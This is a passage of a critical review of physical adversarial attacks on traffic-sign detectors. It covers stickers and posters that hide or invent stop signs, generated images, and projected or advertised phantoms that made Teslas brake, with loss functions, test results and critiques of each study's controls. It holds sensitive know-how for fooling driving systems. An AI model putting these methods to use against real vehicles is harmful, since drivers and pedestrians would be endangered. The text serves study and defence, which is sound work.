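For the classifiers, the group had captured such variation in photographs. With detectors, they found it too complicated to align the pattern with the sign in each photo. In a simulated view, the software applies the same movement to the sign and the pattern, so they always line up. But simulation can miss physical effects, as the group had pointed out in the earlier work.

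The paper's introduction lists changes in perspective, size and position, but its explanation of the method describes only rotation and position, so it is not entirely clear which changes the researchers simulated. Size matters a great deal for a sign that a camera approaches, so anyone rebuilding the attack would have to guess at an important setting.

### Total variation instead of the p-norm

With the p-norm as the size penalty, the patterns came out very pixelated, and this weakened the attack, especially at longer distances. The group replaced the p-norm with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If a(i, j) is the change in row i and column j of the masked pattern, then

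TV = Σ over i, j of ( |a(i+1, j) − a(i, j)| + |a(i, j+1) − a(i, j)| )

On a grid of four by four pixels, a striped pattern might have 1 1 0 0 in every row, while a chequered pattern alternates rows of 1 0 1 0 and 0 1 0 1. Each pattern changes eight pixels by 1, so both have a 1-norm of 8 and a 2-norm of about 2.83, and the old penalty is the same for both. In the striped pattern, neighbouring pixels differ only between the second and third columns, once in each of the four rows, so the total variation is 4. In the chequered pattern, all 24 pairs of neighbours differ, so the total variation is 24.

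When the camera moves back until each two-by-two block of pixels merges into one, the striped pattern shrinks to a two-by-two grid in which both rows are 1 0, so it keeps its shape. The chequered pattern becomes a uniform 0.5 and disappears. A penalty on total variation therefore makes the search favour patterns that a distant camera can still record. Eykholt and colleagues report that the penalty increased the range of the attack, but they don't give figures for the gain.

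The full objective for hiding a sign from a detector is then

λ · TV(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J_d( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y* ) ]

Without the p-norm, this sum does not limit how strong the change is. A sticker in one solid colour has no total variation except at its edges, however much it differs from the red beneath it. The group wanted patterns that people would mistake for graffiti or a lighting effect, but bold blocks of colour also fit the new objective. Such blocks should survive smoothing too, as the large patterns of Lu, Sibai and Fabry did.

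### Four results from short videos

The researchers printed the poster at the size of a US stop sign and laid it over a real one. For the sticker attack, they put only the two rectangles on a real sign. They filmed each version indoors and outdoors for several seconds, starting 30 feet (about 9 metres) away and stopping when the sign was completely out of frame. They then ran YOLO v2 on the videos to test the attacks in a white-box setting.

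| Frames in which YOLO v2 reported no stop sign | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 210 of 247 (85%) |
| Outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |

Indoors, the stickers worked about as well as the poster, although they left most of the red surface and the lettering visible. Both worked less well outdoors, where YOLO detected the sign with the poster in 27% of frames, compared with 14% indoors, and the sign with the stickers in 37%, compared with 15%. Eykholt and colleagues attribute the better indoor results to the stable conditions in the laboratory.

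The choice of detector probably explains some of the difference between the 2018 paper's results and those of the Illinois group, which could not confine a working pattern to part of a sign. The Illinois group attacked Faster R-CNN, and the 2018 paper's stickers also did much worse outdoors on that detector than on YOLO v2.

The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was outside the picture. As the camera comes close, the edges of the sign leave the frame first. The stickers near the top and bottom soon go too, leaving only ordinary red sign with white letters. Eykholt and colleagues found that YOLO v2 very often detected the stop sign at this point. They saw no such change with the poster, presumably because its pattern covers the whole face, so any visible part still carries some of it.

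These late frames count towards the totals because filming continued until the sign was completely out of view. They lower the stickers' success rate but matter little for safety, since a car that detects a stop sign only as the sign leaves the picture has no room to stop. The published counts do not separate the late frames from the earlier ones, so the stickers' success rate over the rest of the approach may have been higher than 63%.

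### How much the frame counts prove

Each percentage in the table seems to come from a single short clip. Eykholt and colleagues do not give the frame rate, but at 30 frames per second, a common rate for video, 236 frames last about eight seconds. Covering 30 feet in that time is a slow walking pace. A car at 25 miles per hour would cover the same distance in 0.8 seconds, so the camera would record about 25 frames, with more motion blur.

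Frames from one clip are also far from independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same view. If YOLO misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. If the 215 frames of the outdoor poster test were independent, the usual margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, but one clip isn't enough to calculate it. The outdoor gap between poster and stickers is nine percentage points, or about 21 frames, and 0.7 seconds of glare or a shaky hand could produce it. The counts are good evidence that both attacks can hide a sign for most of a short approach, but weak evidence that one works better than the other.

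Eykholt and colleagues say they ran the same videos through both detectors, but their frame totals for the two differ in all four tests. In the indoor poster test, they report 236 frames for YOLO v2 and 220 for Faster R-CNN. They do not explain the difference or say which frames they left out.

A more serious omission is the clean control. In their work on classifiers, the same group had counted a view as a success only if the classifier correctly labelled an unmodified sign from the same distance and angle:

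success rate = (views where the clean sign is read correctly and the altered sign gets the target label) ÷ (views where the clean sign is read correctly)

If a classifier labels the clean sign correctly in 12 of 15 views, and the altered sign gets the target label in 9 of those 12, the attack's success rate is 75%. The other three views are excluded. The tables in the detector paper don't include this clean-sign control, so part of the result could in principle come from signs the detector would have missed anyway.

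### A later attempt to repeat the test

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) helped to fill this gap. They asked the original researchers for their code, could not get it, and rebuilt the attack. In the original outdoor setup, over the same 30 feet, their version hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 61.0% of frames, compared with 63.5% for the original stickers. Because this close agreement came from a different team using a different print, it supports the 2018 result more strongly than extra frames from the first clip would have.

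In the earlier tests the camera moved straight towards the sign, but a real stop sign stands at the side of the road. Wang and colleagues then filmed along the direction of travel, from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded an unmodified sign in the same way. The table shows how often YOLO v2 detected each sign. Each figure is based on at least 400 frames.

| Distance | Plain sign detected | Sign with RP2 pattern detected |
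|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The plain-sign column shows that YOLO v2 never missed an unmodified sign within 10 metres. A control with a plain sign would therefore probably have shown few misses over the 9 metres that Eykholt and colleagues filmed for the 2018 experiment. The camera and location were different, and the detection threshold may have been too, but ordinary misses seem unlikely to explain rates of 63% to 86%.

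The other column shows that from the roadside, the pattern hid the sign in 42% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Beyond 10 metres, YOLO detected the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one. The steep fall from 61% may be due to the angle, since the group that designed the attack had also used a camera moving straight at the sign. It may also be due to the last 4 metres, which the original test included and the roadside test left out.

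Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 71.2% for the attack, which is its average miss rate over nine distance ranges. The plain sign's average miss rate over the same ranges is 66.4%, so the pattern accounts for about five percentage points. Nearly all the rest comes from distances at which YOLO v2 could not detect any stop sign. The 2018 test avoided this problem by using only short distances, so it could not show whether the attack works where a driver or a car has to decide to brake. Wang and colleagues estimate that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, which puts the whole 2018 test inside the car's braking distance.

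### Which threshold applies

Eykholt and colleagues give a threshold of 0.1 for their experiments, lower than YOLO's default of 25%. If the frame counts use 0.1, they are conservative, because the sign would be hidden in at least as many frames of the same videos at the default setting. If the researchers left the threshold at 25% for the videos, some of the hidden signs would reappear at 0.1, but the paper gives no scores from which to work out how many. The December 2017 demonstration used 25%, so its near-total success is not directly comparable with the later percentages.

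### Limits the researchers acknowledged

The full paper makes more cautious claims than the blog post. Eykholt and colleagues call their attacks proofs of concept and describe their test settings as relatively controlled. They thought an attacker would have to change the sign's large features, such as its apparent outline, to fool a detector when poor light, distance or a sharp angle hides the details of the pattern, but they did not test this.

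They also left moving vehicles and complete driving systems to future work. In all four tests, the attack would succeed under a majority vote over the whole clip. But a car has to decide during the approach, so it matters where in each clip the detections occurred, which the 2018 paper does not report. In the December video, the detections occurred only at close range, which is the more dangerous case.

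Other teams have since tested attacks on full systems. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the rebuilt attack never made a car run a stop sign at 25 miles per hour. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some printed attacks on commercial systems succeeded every time against particular functions, but most did much worse than the laboratory results had suggested.

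## 2018 to 2024: printed patterns detected as stop signs that are not there

In their 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues also designed a sticker to make YOLO v2 report a stop sign on an ordinary wall. Their disappearance attack had used a mask to keep the pattern in a fixed place on a real sign. This creation attack had no sign, so the algorithm placed the mask at random positions in the scene. The finished sticker was intended to work wherever someone put it.

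### Box confidence first, then the label

YOLO v2's score is the product of box confidence and class probability. The algorithm first raised the box confidence until it passed a limit τ of 0.2, then raised only the stop-sign probability. Once that probability passed 50%, the score was above 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the group's detection threshold.

These targets leave little margin, because YOLO v2 by default discards any box whose confidence multiplied by its stop-sign probability is below 0.25. A box with a confidence of 0.2 is therefore discarded even if its stop-sign probability is 1.

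The loss printed in the paper does not match this description. In slightly simplified notation, it is

object = 1 if P_box(s, b) > τ, and 0 otherwise

J_c = object + (1 − object) · P(s, b, stop sign)

P_box is the confidence of box b in grid cell s, and P is its stop-sign probability. While the confidence is below 0.2, "object" is 0 and the loss equals the stop-sign probability, so the search would first raise that probability. Once the confidence passes 0.2, the loss is 1, its best possible value, whatever the stop-sign probability. A box with a confidence of 0.21 and a stop-sign probability of 0.01 would therefore score 1, although the product of the two is about 0.002, far below the threshold. The formula also gives the search no way to raise the confidence, because "object" stays at 0 until the confidence passes 0.2.

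The prose supports the opposite order. One formula that fits it is

J_c = (1 − object) · P_box(s, b) + object · (1 + P(s, b, stop sign))

The algorithm would maximise this quantity. Only a higher confidence increases it until the limit is passed, after which only a higher stop-sign probability does. The added 1 ensures that crossing the limit always increases the quantity. The mistake is probably in the printed formula rather than in the experiment, since the sticker did produce detections.

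### The first videos

The group put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues called the result preliminary and said they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding signs. They found the attack more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. They presumed this was because they had simulated fewer viewing conditions when they computed the pattern.

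Using several copies also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If a frame counted as a success when YOLO detected a stop sign anywhere in it, four stickers that each worked independently in 30% of frames would together succeed in 76%. Stickers in the same video are not independent, but a single sticker may still have done worse than the published range suggests. YOLO v2 is unlikely to detect stop signs on a bare office wall, so ordinary false detections probably explain very little of the result.

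Eykholt and colleagues suggested that such stickers could be used for denial-of-service attacks on road-sign detectors. A denial-of-service attack makes a computer system useless, often by flooding it with bogus requests, which here would be false stop signs. A car that obeyed them would keep stopping for no reason, and a driver who got too many false warnings might switch the system off and lose the correct warnings too. The group did not test such an attack on a car.

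### One pattern for near and far

Zhao and colleagues extended the range of the creation attack from 3 metres to 25. They attacked YOLO v3, which detects objects at three scales with a separate grid for each. The finest grid, 52 by 52 cells, is for small objects. A detection at any of the three scales is enough, so the attacker can choose the easiest. They chose the finest grid because it relies on few pixels and features.

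A poster looks small enough for the finest grid only from far away. The solution was a nested pattern, which has a second pattern in its centre. From close up, the whole poster is too large for that grid, but its centre is about the right size. A poster 60 centimetres wide at 20 metres looks as wide as its central 15 centimetres do at 5 metres.

The algorithm computes both parts in one search. At each step, it adjusts the whole pattern if the poster appears at or below a set size in the current view, and only the centre if the poster appears larger. The two parts must not interfere with each other, which is possible because a distant camera blurs the fine detail in the centre.

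The loss for the cell that contains the middle of the poster is

(1 − C) + β · Σ over classes j of (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

C is the box confidence and pⱼ the predicted probability of class j. The target yⱼ is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class, and β weights the second term. With a confidence of 0.7, a stop-sign probability of 0.8, a probability of 0.1 for one other class and β = 1, the loss is 0.3 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.35. Unlike in the two-stage method of Eykholt and colleagues, the loss keeps falling as confidence rises all the way to 1, which should help the pattern pass stricter thresholds.

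Zhao and colleagues printed the pattern as a poster 60 centimetres square and filmed it with phones. On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 reported a stop sign in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle up to 60 degrees. At 10 to 15 metres, the rate was above 70% for angles up to 45 degrees. Head-on, the rate stayed above 80% up to 25 metres. On a sunny day, the poster worked well at 5 to 15 metres and angles up to 45 degrees, but the rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres. The group attributed this drop to reflections.

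The team also filmed the poster from a moving car, starting 25 metres away. On a straight road, the attack succeeded in 63% of frames at 6 km/h and 76% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the rates were 81% and 78%. The higher speed did not consistently weaken the attack, though 30 km/h is still slow for a road. The team recorded these videos on a phone, so they did not test whether a car would brake.

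The poster worked best at close range and narrow angles, while the same group's hiding attack did better from far away and from the side. A creation attack can be dangerous at close range, because a stop sign suddenly detected within 10 metres may make the car brake abruptly. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so a single detection can be enough for a creation attack.

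### Pictures from image generators

The patterns described so far came from long searches against a particular detector. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) asked whether an image generator could produce such patterns without any search. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written prompt. The group kept the words "stop sign" in its prompts but asked for something a real stop sign would not have.

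They altered four features that people use to recognise a stop sign: shape, colour, text and surface pattern. Typical prompts were "square stop sign", "blue stop sign" and "stop sign with 'hello' on it". They used three generators, making 50 images with each one for every combination of features. They ran five detectors, including YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, on the images with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the average share of images in which the detectors found a stop sign.

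| What the prompt changed | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% |

The rows with one change are weak evidence of an attack. A blue octagon with the word "STOP" keeps three of the four features, and many people would call it a stop sign in the wrong colour. The last row, with all four changes, is a better test. Its average over the three generators is 22%, and the 32% that Sato and colleagues quote in their introduction is the result for DeepFloyd IF alone. The detectors also differed widely on the DeepFloyd images with all four changes. YOLO v3 found a stop sign in 60% of them, and YOLO v5 found none.

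Generators do not always follow a prompt, so some of these pictures may have shown stop signs. To check, the group showed DeepFloyd images that had fooled at least one detector to 82 people and asked whether each contained a stop sign. Only 7% of the answers were yes for images with altered text, and 8% for images with all four changes. These answers are the basis of the paper's main claim, that detectors recognise 88% of the altered-text images as stop signs while 93% of people do not.

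The control weakens this claim. Participants answered yes only 65% of the time for photographs of real stop signs, compared with 82% for real horses and 88% for real fire hydrants. With about a third of the answers wrong for real signs, a "no" is not very reliable evidence that a picture doesn't look like a stop sign, though the drop from 65% to 7% is too large to dismiss. The two main figures also come from different sets of images: the detectors processed all 50, and the participants saw three.

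Participants responded very differently in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where 68% took images made with this method for ordinary traffic signs. Ma and colleagues used their own prompts and found that the generator often left the word "STOP" in the picture. They also pasted such images into 1,000 varied scenes and ran eight detectors on them. The detectors found a stop sign in 45.8% of cases when the image contained the word and in 15.3% when it did not. Ma and colleagues were comparing the method with a new one of their own, so they had an interest in showing its weaknesses, although two members of Sato's team also worked on the study.

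The paper's own method combines a generator with a search against YOLO v5, and scores pictures higher if they match a description of something else, such as a painted ghost. In the same digital test, the eight detectors reported a stop sign in 82.7% of cases on average. In outdoor videos at distances up to 30 metres, a printed version was detected as a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

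### Why detectors accept the generated images

Sato and colleagues suspected that the generators add "non-robust features", subtle patterns that help a network predict a label but mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images processed to remove such patterns. Each recognised 93% of the pictures made with the plain prompt. For pictures with all four changes, accuracy fell to 78% for the ordinary classifier and 61% for the other. The hypothesis predicts this larger drop, because the second classifier had not learned the subtle patterns.

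But the effect almost disappeared for DeepFloyd IF, the generator whose fully altered pictures fooled the detectors most often. The second classifier still labelled 92% of those pictures as stop signs, compared with 98% for the ordinary one. Visible features may therefore explain much of the result. People rejected signs with the wrong text, while the detectors reacted more to shape and pattern, so people and detectors could disagree about a red octagon that reads "hello" even if it contained no hidden signal. Sato and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established the cause.

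The researchers also tested 11 prints on a Tesla Model 3, made from ordinary sheets of paper taped together and held in front of the windscreen cameras. The car displayed a stop sign for eight of them. The researchers had chosen the 11 pictures for their high scores on detectors, especially YOLO v5, so the 73% success rate doesn't apply to generated images in general. The attacks were less reliable at other distances, and the researchers thought they might not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

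The successful prints came from a mix of prompts, which Sato and colleagues listed in a supplement to the 2024 version of the paper. One print came from a prompt for a "spring green diamond shape stop sign with a diamond on it". Two others came from the plain prompt "stop sign", although the researchers said the pictures did not look like stop signs. A blue square with "hello" and a checkerboard worked when Stable Diffusion 2 drew it but failed when DeepFloyd IF did. The Tesla test had no user study of its own, so we don't know how many of the eight prints people would have recognised as stop signs.

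### Projected people and signs on screens

An attacker can also show the car a picture of a real object. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) calls such pictures phantoms and tests them on two versions of the Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. The Tesla braked for a person projected onto the road, and a projected road sign made the Mobileye device issue a false notification. The attacker didn't need access to the detector or have to search for a pattern, because the image was meant to look like the real object.

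The group also showed signs in video advertisements, too briefly for people to notice easily. *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021) describes a test in which they added a stop sign to half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped. This is stronger evidence of danger than the Model 3 test, in which the researchers checked only the car's display. In another test, a sign shown for an eighth of a second was enough.

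Nassi and colleagues argue that phantoms work because detectors recognise objects but have never learned to tell real ones from fakes, not because of a software bug. They also note that the Tesla acted on its camera's detection even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors detected no object, which they attribute to a "better safe than sorry" policy. This explanation fits the projected person, which has no solid body for radar to detect. It fits the television less well, because a screen is a solid object, and a real stop sign is also a flat picture on a thin surface.

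### A faulty model or a fake sign

If a photograph of a stop sign, the poster by Zhao and colleagues, and a blue square that reads "hello" were printed and placed beside a road, a detector might report a stop sign for all three, but these would be different kinds of mistake.

The detector has described the photograph of a stop sign correctly. The mistake comes later, when the car treats the picture as a sign it must obey. A person would also recognise the stop sign but might ignore it because it is part of an advertisement. Human drivers would also stop for a full-size metal copy at a junction, so detecting that copy would not be considered the detector's mistake.

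The poster is an attack on the model because the detector reports a stop sign where the poster does not depict one. The results support this, since they vary more between detectors than they would for a photograph of a stop sign. In the digital test by Ma and colleagues, YOLO v3, the model used to compute the poster, reported a stop sign in 98.6% of cases, and the other seven detectors did so in 0.5% to 20.4%. Zhao and colleagues had measured a rate of about 50% on three other detectors in their own outdoor videos, so the poster does not exploit a weakness of YOLO v3 alone.

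The blue square is harder to classify, and so are many of the generated images. Sato and colleagues sensibly require that a valid attack fool the detector and that people not see the target object. Researchers need to apply both conditions to the same images. If a detector reports a stop sign in 80 of 100 pictures, and people also see one in 30 of those 80, only 50 count as attacks on the model. The study also needs real signs as a control, because if participants often fail to recognise real stop signs, the attacks will look stealthier than they are.

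A car might stop wrongly in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better training could teach a detector to ignore the poster, but not to reject an exact copy of a stop sign, which looks the same as a real one. To reject the copy, the car would need other information, such as the sign's surroundings or a map of where real signs stand.

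## 2018 to 2022: hiding signs at longer distances and wider angles

Eykholt and colleagues tested only a head-on approach over the last 9 metres. Between 2018 and 2022, three other groups designed white-box disappearance attacks to work from further away and from the side.

### ShapeShifter

ShapeShifter, by Chen and colleagues, came out a few months before the full paper on YOLO v2. It attacks Faster R-CNN by changing the labels of all the proposed regions that cover the sign. The algorithm minimises

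E[ (1/m) · Σ over proposals r of L(F(r), y′) ] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

Here x is the ordinary sign, x′ the altered one and m the number of proposals. F(r) is the list of class probabilities for region r, and L is small when the probability of y′, the attacker's target label, is high in F(r). The last term penalises changes to the sign, with weight c.

An attack that optimizes an average over regions could still leave one region classified as a stop sign. The logarithmic loss common in classification makes this less likely because, for the same increase in probability, the loss falls most for the region furthest from the wanted label. Suppose the wanted label is "person" and three regions give it probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Their losses, the negative natural logarithms, are 0.22, 0.51 and 2.30. Raising the third probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the total loss by 0.69, while raising the first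 from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.12.

The filter that discards overlapping proposals was an obstacle because it either keeps a proposal or deletes it. A small change to one pixel usually doesn't change which, so the optimiser gets no information about which way to adjust the pixel. Chen and colleagues got round this by running the first stage in every round, treating the surviving proposals as fixed, and adjusting the pattern only to change their labels. Because each round starts with fresh proposals, the method also deals with the new proposals that had caused problems for Xie and colleagues in digital images. Chen and colleagues did not directly try to stop proposals from forming.

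The group used EOT to make the pattern work from many viewpoints. In each round, the software randomly resized, rotated and moved the sign and pasted it onto a background image. The pattern could cover the whole red area but not the white letters. Chen and colleagues had found that penalising the total change was a poor way to limit what people notice, because people are more sensitive to colour changes on light surfaces. Leaving the letters white allowed a much stronger pattern on the red while keeping "STOP" readable.

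### A person, a sports ball or anything else

The group made two targeted patterns, one for "person" and one for "sports ball", and an untargeted one. The targeted patterns push every region towards one label, while the untargeted one succeeds if the detector gives the sign any label other than "stop sign" or doesn't detect it at all. The researchers chose the two targets because people and balls are fairly similar to stop signs in size and shape. Some labels suit distant signs better than others, because the detector could recognise a kite that was very small in the image, but not a truck that small.

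The researchers photographed each printed sign indoors from 15 positions. The table shows the label with the highest score, if that score was at least 30%.

| Distance | Angles | "Person" pattern | "Sports ball" pattern | Untargeted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet (1.5 m) | 0° to 60° | person 4, stop sign 1 | sports ball 1, cake 3, stop sign 1 | clock 2, cake 1, stop sign 2 |
| 10 feet (3 m) | 0° to 30° | person 3 | cake 3 | clock 3 |
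| 15 feet (4.6 m) | 0° and 15° | person 1, nothing 1 | cake 2 | clock 2 |
| 20 feet (6.1 m) | 0° and 15° | person 2 | sports ball 2 | clock 2 |
| 25 to 40 feet (7.6 to 12 m) | 0° | person 3 | sports ball 3 | nothing 1, stop sign 2 |

The "person" pattern produced its intended label in 13 of 15 photos (87%) and the "sports ball" pattern in 6 (40%). Each kept "stop sign" from being the top label in 14 photos (93%). The untargeted pattern did this in only 11 (73%), although its goal was the easiest. Fainter versions of the three patterns kept "stop sign" from being the top label in only 13% to 53% of photos.

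These counts slightly overstate how often the patterns hid the sign, because the detector can report a stop sign alongside a higher-scoring "person" box. Chen and colleagues also counted every photo in which the same detector reported a stop sign with a score of at least 30%. There were three for the "person" pattern, one for "sports ball" and five for the untargeted one, so by this stricter standard the patterns hid the sign in 12, 14 and 10 of the 15 photos.

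All three patterns failed at 60 degrees, which the group attributed to not simulating side views during optimisation. But they photographed each pattern only once at that angle, from 5 feet away. Every photo from beyond 20 feet was head-on, so the indoor test can't show how well the patterns work from the side at long distances.

The drive-by test was more informative. The group put each print next to a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 200 feet (60 metres) away, while a phone filmed from the dashboard.

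| Pattern | Frames | Labelled "stop sign" | Given the intended label | Given another label | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | – | 6 (bird) | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign beside the print in every frame. The two signs shared the same light, camera and distance, so ordinary misses can't explain the result. This is a much better control than the Illinois group's smaller plain sign. But each pattern was filmed in only one run, and the paper does not break the counts down by distance.

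On the road, the targeted patterns mostly hid the sign from the detector, which is more dangerous for a car than mislabeling it. The "person" pattern produced a person in 47% of frames, compared with 87% of the indoor photos. The untargeted pattern, the weakest indoors, hid the sign in every frame of the drive. A ranking based on 15 indoor photos is therefore a poor guide to which pattern works best on a road.

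The sports ball mistake is less surprising given the pattern, which Chen and colleagues admit looks like a baseball or tennis ball painted on the upper right of the sign. The detector drew its box around that part. The researchers thought people would notice the patterns but still recognise a stop sign.

### Stickers that disturb the hidden layers

Zhao and colleagues, who also designed the nested pattern for creation attacks, wanted to hide a sign with stickers covering only 20% to 25% of it. They attacked YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. In addition to lowering the detector's final scores, they tried to disrupt the features it computes on the way there. Their loss is

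α · C + β · p + c / D

C is the box confidence and p is the stop-sign probability. D measures how much the stickers change the detector's internal features. To compute D, the software runs the network on two images that are identical except for the stickers. In selected hidden layers, it averages the part of each feature map that covers the sign, then scales the resulting list of numbers for each image. D is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Because D is in the denominator, the loss falls as the features move further from those of a plain sign.

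The group set α and β to 1 and c to 0.1. Suppose a box starts with a confidence of 0.6, a stop-sign probability of 0.9 and a feature difference D of 0.05. The loss is 0.6 + 0.9 + 2 = 3.5, mostly from the last term. When D reaches 0.5, that term falls to 0.2 and the two scores make up most of the loss. The search therefore mainly changes the features at first and mainly lowers the scores later.

The second part of the method deals with backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues suspected that detectors learn where stop signs usually appear, which would make a sign on a pole beside a road harder to hide than one on a random background. Their tests supported this. The table shows how often the detectors missed a printed sign with stickers when the camera faced it from 1 to 25 metres away.

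| | Indoors, no pole | Indoors, on a pole | Outdoors, no pole | Outdoors, on a pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 100% | 92% | 77% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91% | 75% | 81% | 67% |

The realistic setting almost halved the success rate against YOLO v3. A laboratory sign without a pole is therefore an easy target, and indoor results for other attacks probably also overstate how well they work on a road.

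The group used this weakness to improve the stickers. They collected photos with a search engine, and their software added the altered sign. It replaced any stop sign already in a photo, matching the size and estimated angle, and placed the altered sign beside the road in photos that showed only a road. A pattern that hid the sign on a blank background but failed in these scenes then had a high loss, so the optimization had to improve it.

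Zhao and colleagues measured the gain from each part of their attack outdoors, with the camera facing the sign from 5 to 25 metres away. Realistic backgrounds raised the success rate from 31% to 53% on YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. Adding the hidden-layer term to the loss raised the YOLO v3 rate further, from 53% to 60%. On YOLO v3, the backgrounds therefore contributed about three times as much as the hidden-layer term. Each comparison used the same detector and range of distances throughout, so it is more reliable than a comparison with another group's attack.

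The group also tried four styles of sticker, including shapes and letters. Outdoors, three of the styles hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 53% to 77% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 78% to 88%. The fourth, a red style meant to blend in with the sign, hid it from each detector in only about 30% of frames.

### Testing the stickers from the side and from far away

The YOLO v3 stickers worked better at long range than close up, and better from the side than head-on. Zhao and colleagues filmed a plain stop sign to check whether the detector's own weakness explained the advantage at wide angles, and said it did not. The following comparison uses their published plain-sign results, averaged over the same distances and angles.

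| Outdoor view | Sign with stickers missed | Plain sign missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m, all angles | 70% | under 1% | about 70 points |
| 20–25 m, all angles | 89% | 15% | 74 points |
| Head-on, 5–25 m | 60% | 2% | 58 points |
| 60° to the side, 5–25 m | 83% | 9% | 74 points |

The stickers had a clearly larger effect from 60 degrees than from straight ahead, even after subtracting the plain signs that YOLO v3 missed, so the control supports the claim about angle. It does not support a similar claim about distance, because most of the apparent gain at 20 to 25 metres comes from YOLO v3 missing plain signs too, especially at 60 degrees, where it missed 28% of them.

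The group also filmed the stickers from a moving car, as it had done with its poster. On a straight road, YOLO v3 missed the sign with stickers in 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the rates were 64% and 60%. Speed made little difference, at least up to 30 km/h.

Zhao and colleagues also reported the attack's success rate over its best 100 consecutive frames, about 3.3 seconds, at distances over 10 metres. Outdoors, this rate was at least 93% on both detectors for three of the four sticker styles. A car could still detect the sign before or after those frames, so the success rate over the worst 100 frames would be a better measure of the danger from a disappearance attack.

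### Blur, box selection and a speed-limit sign

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked YOLO v5. They targeted a 40 km/h speed-limit sign because the car they wanted to test recognised only speed limits. They made complete signs in the usual material and size, so this was in effect a poster attack.

They blurred the simulated views to imitate a shaking camera and lowered the resolution to imitate a distant sign. Very small signs in the training images made it harder to find a useful direction for the search, but without them the pattern worked less well from far away. The group therefore used small signs in 20% of the images and larger ones in the rest.

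Another addition was a filter for candidate boxes. With an input of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLO v5 produces 3 × (20² + 40² + 80²) = 25,200 boxes, most of which have nothing to do with the sign. For the disappearance attack, the filter keeps only boxes whose IoU with the sign is above 0.5 and then selects the ten with the highest confidence. The loss over these boxes is

(c / nk) · Σ Σ 1 / (1 − P) + ‖x − x′‖²

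P is the confidence that a box contains an object, n is the number of training images, and k is the number of boxes selected in each image. A box with P = 0.9 contributes 10 to the sum, one with P = 0.5 contributes 2, and one with P = 0.1 contributes 1.1. Lowering the first box to 0.8 reduces the sum by 5, while lowering the second to 0.4 reduces it by only 0.33. Like the loss that Eykholt and colleagues used, this one gives the most weight to the box with the highest confidence, but it also includes the other boxes, so it increases if their confidence rises. It targets the confidence that any object is present, whereas ShapeShifter changes the label.

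Jia and colleagues measured only the complete attack, so it is unclear how much the blur, the lower resolution or the box filter contributed. Their outdoor tests were much larger than the earlier ones, with more than 1,000 video clips covering distances up to 30 metres, angles up to 60 degrees on either side, and sun, cloud and night. The disappearance attack worked best in sunshine. Under cloud, its success rate fell to 50% at 15 to 20 metres from a wide angle on one side and at 25 to 30 metres from roughly straight ahead. At night, it fell below 70% at 10 to 15 metres for some angles, which the group attributed to reflections. Raising the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres made little difference at distances up to 25 metres.

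YOLO v5 missed the sign in 96.5% of 824 frames taken from a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. The group also made signs intended to be mislabelled. One meant to get any wrong label succeeded in 90.5% of frames, and one meant to get the 40 limit labelled as 60 succeeded in 92.9%.

The group counts a frame as a success for hiding only if YOLO v5 also detects the plain sign with a score above 25%. The rule is sensible, but a single video frame can't show both signs in the same place, and the paper does not explain how the researchers matched the frames. They published the detector's scores for the plain sign, which dropped sharply at around 25 metres.

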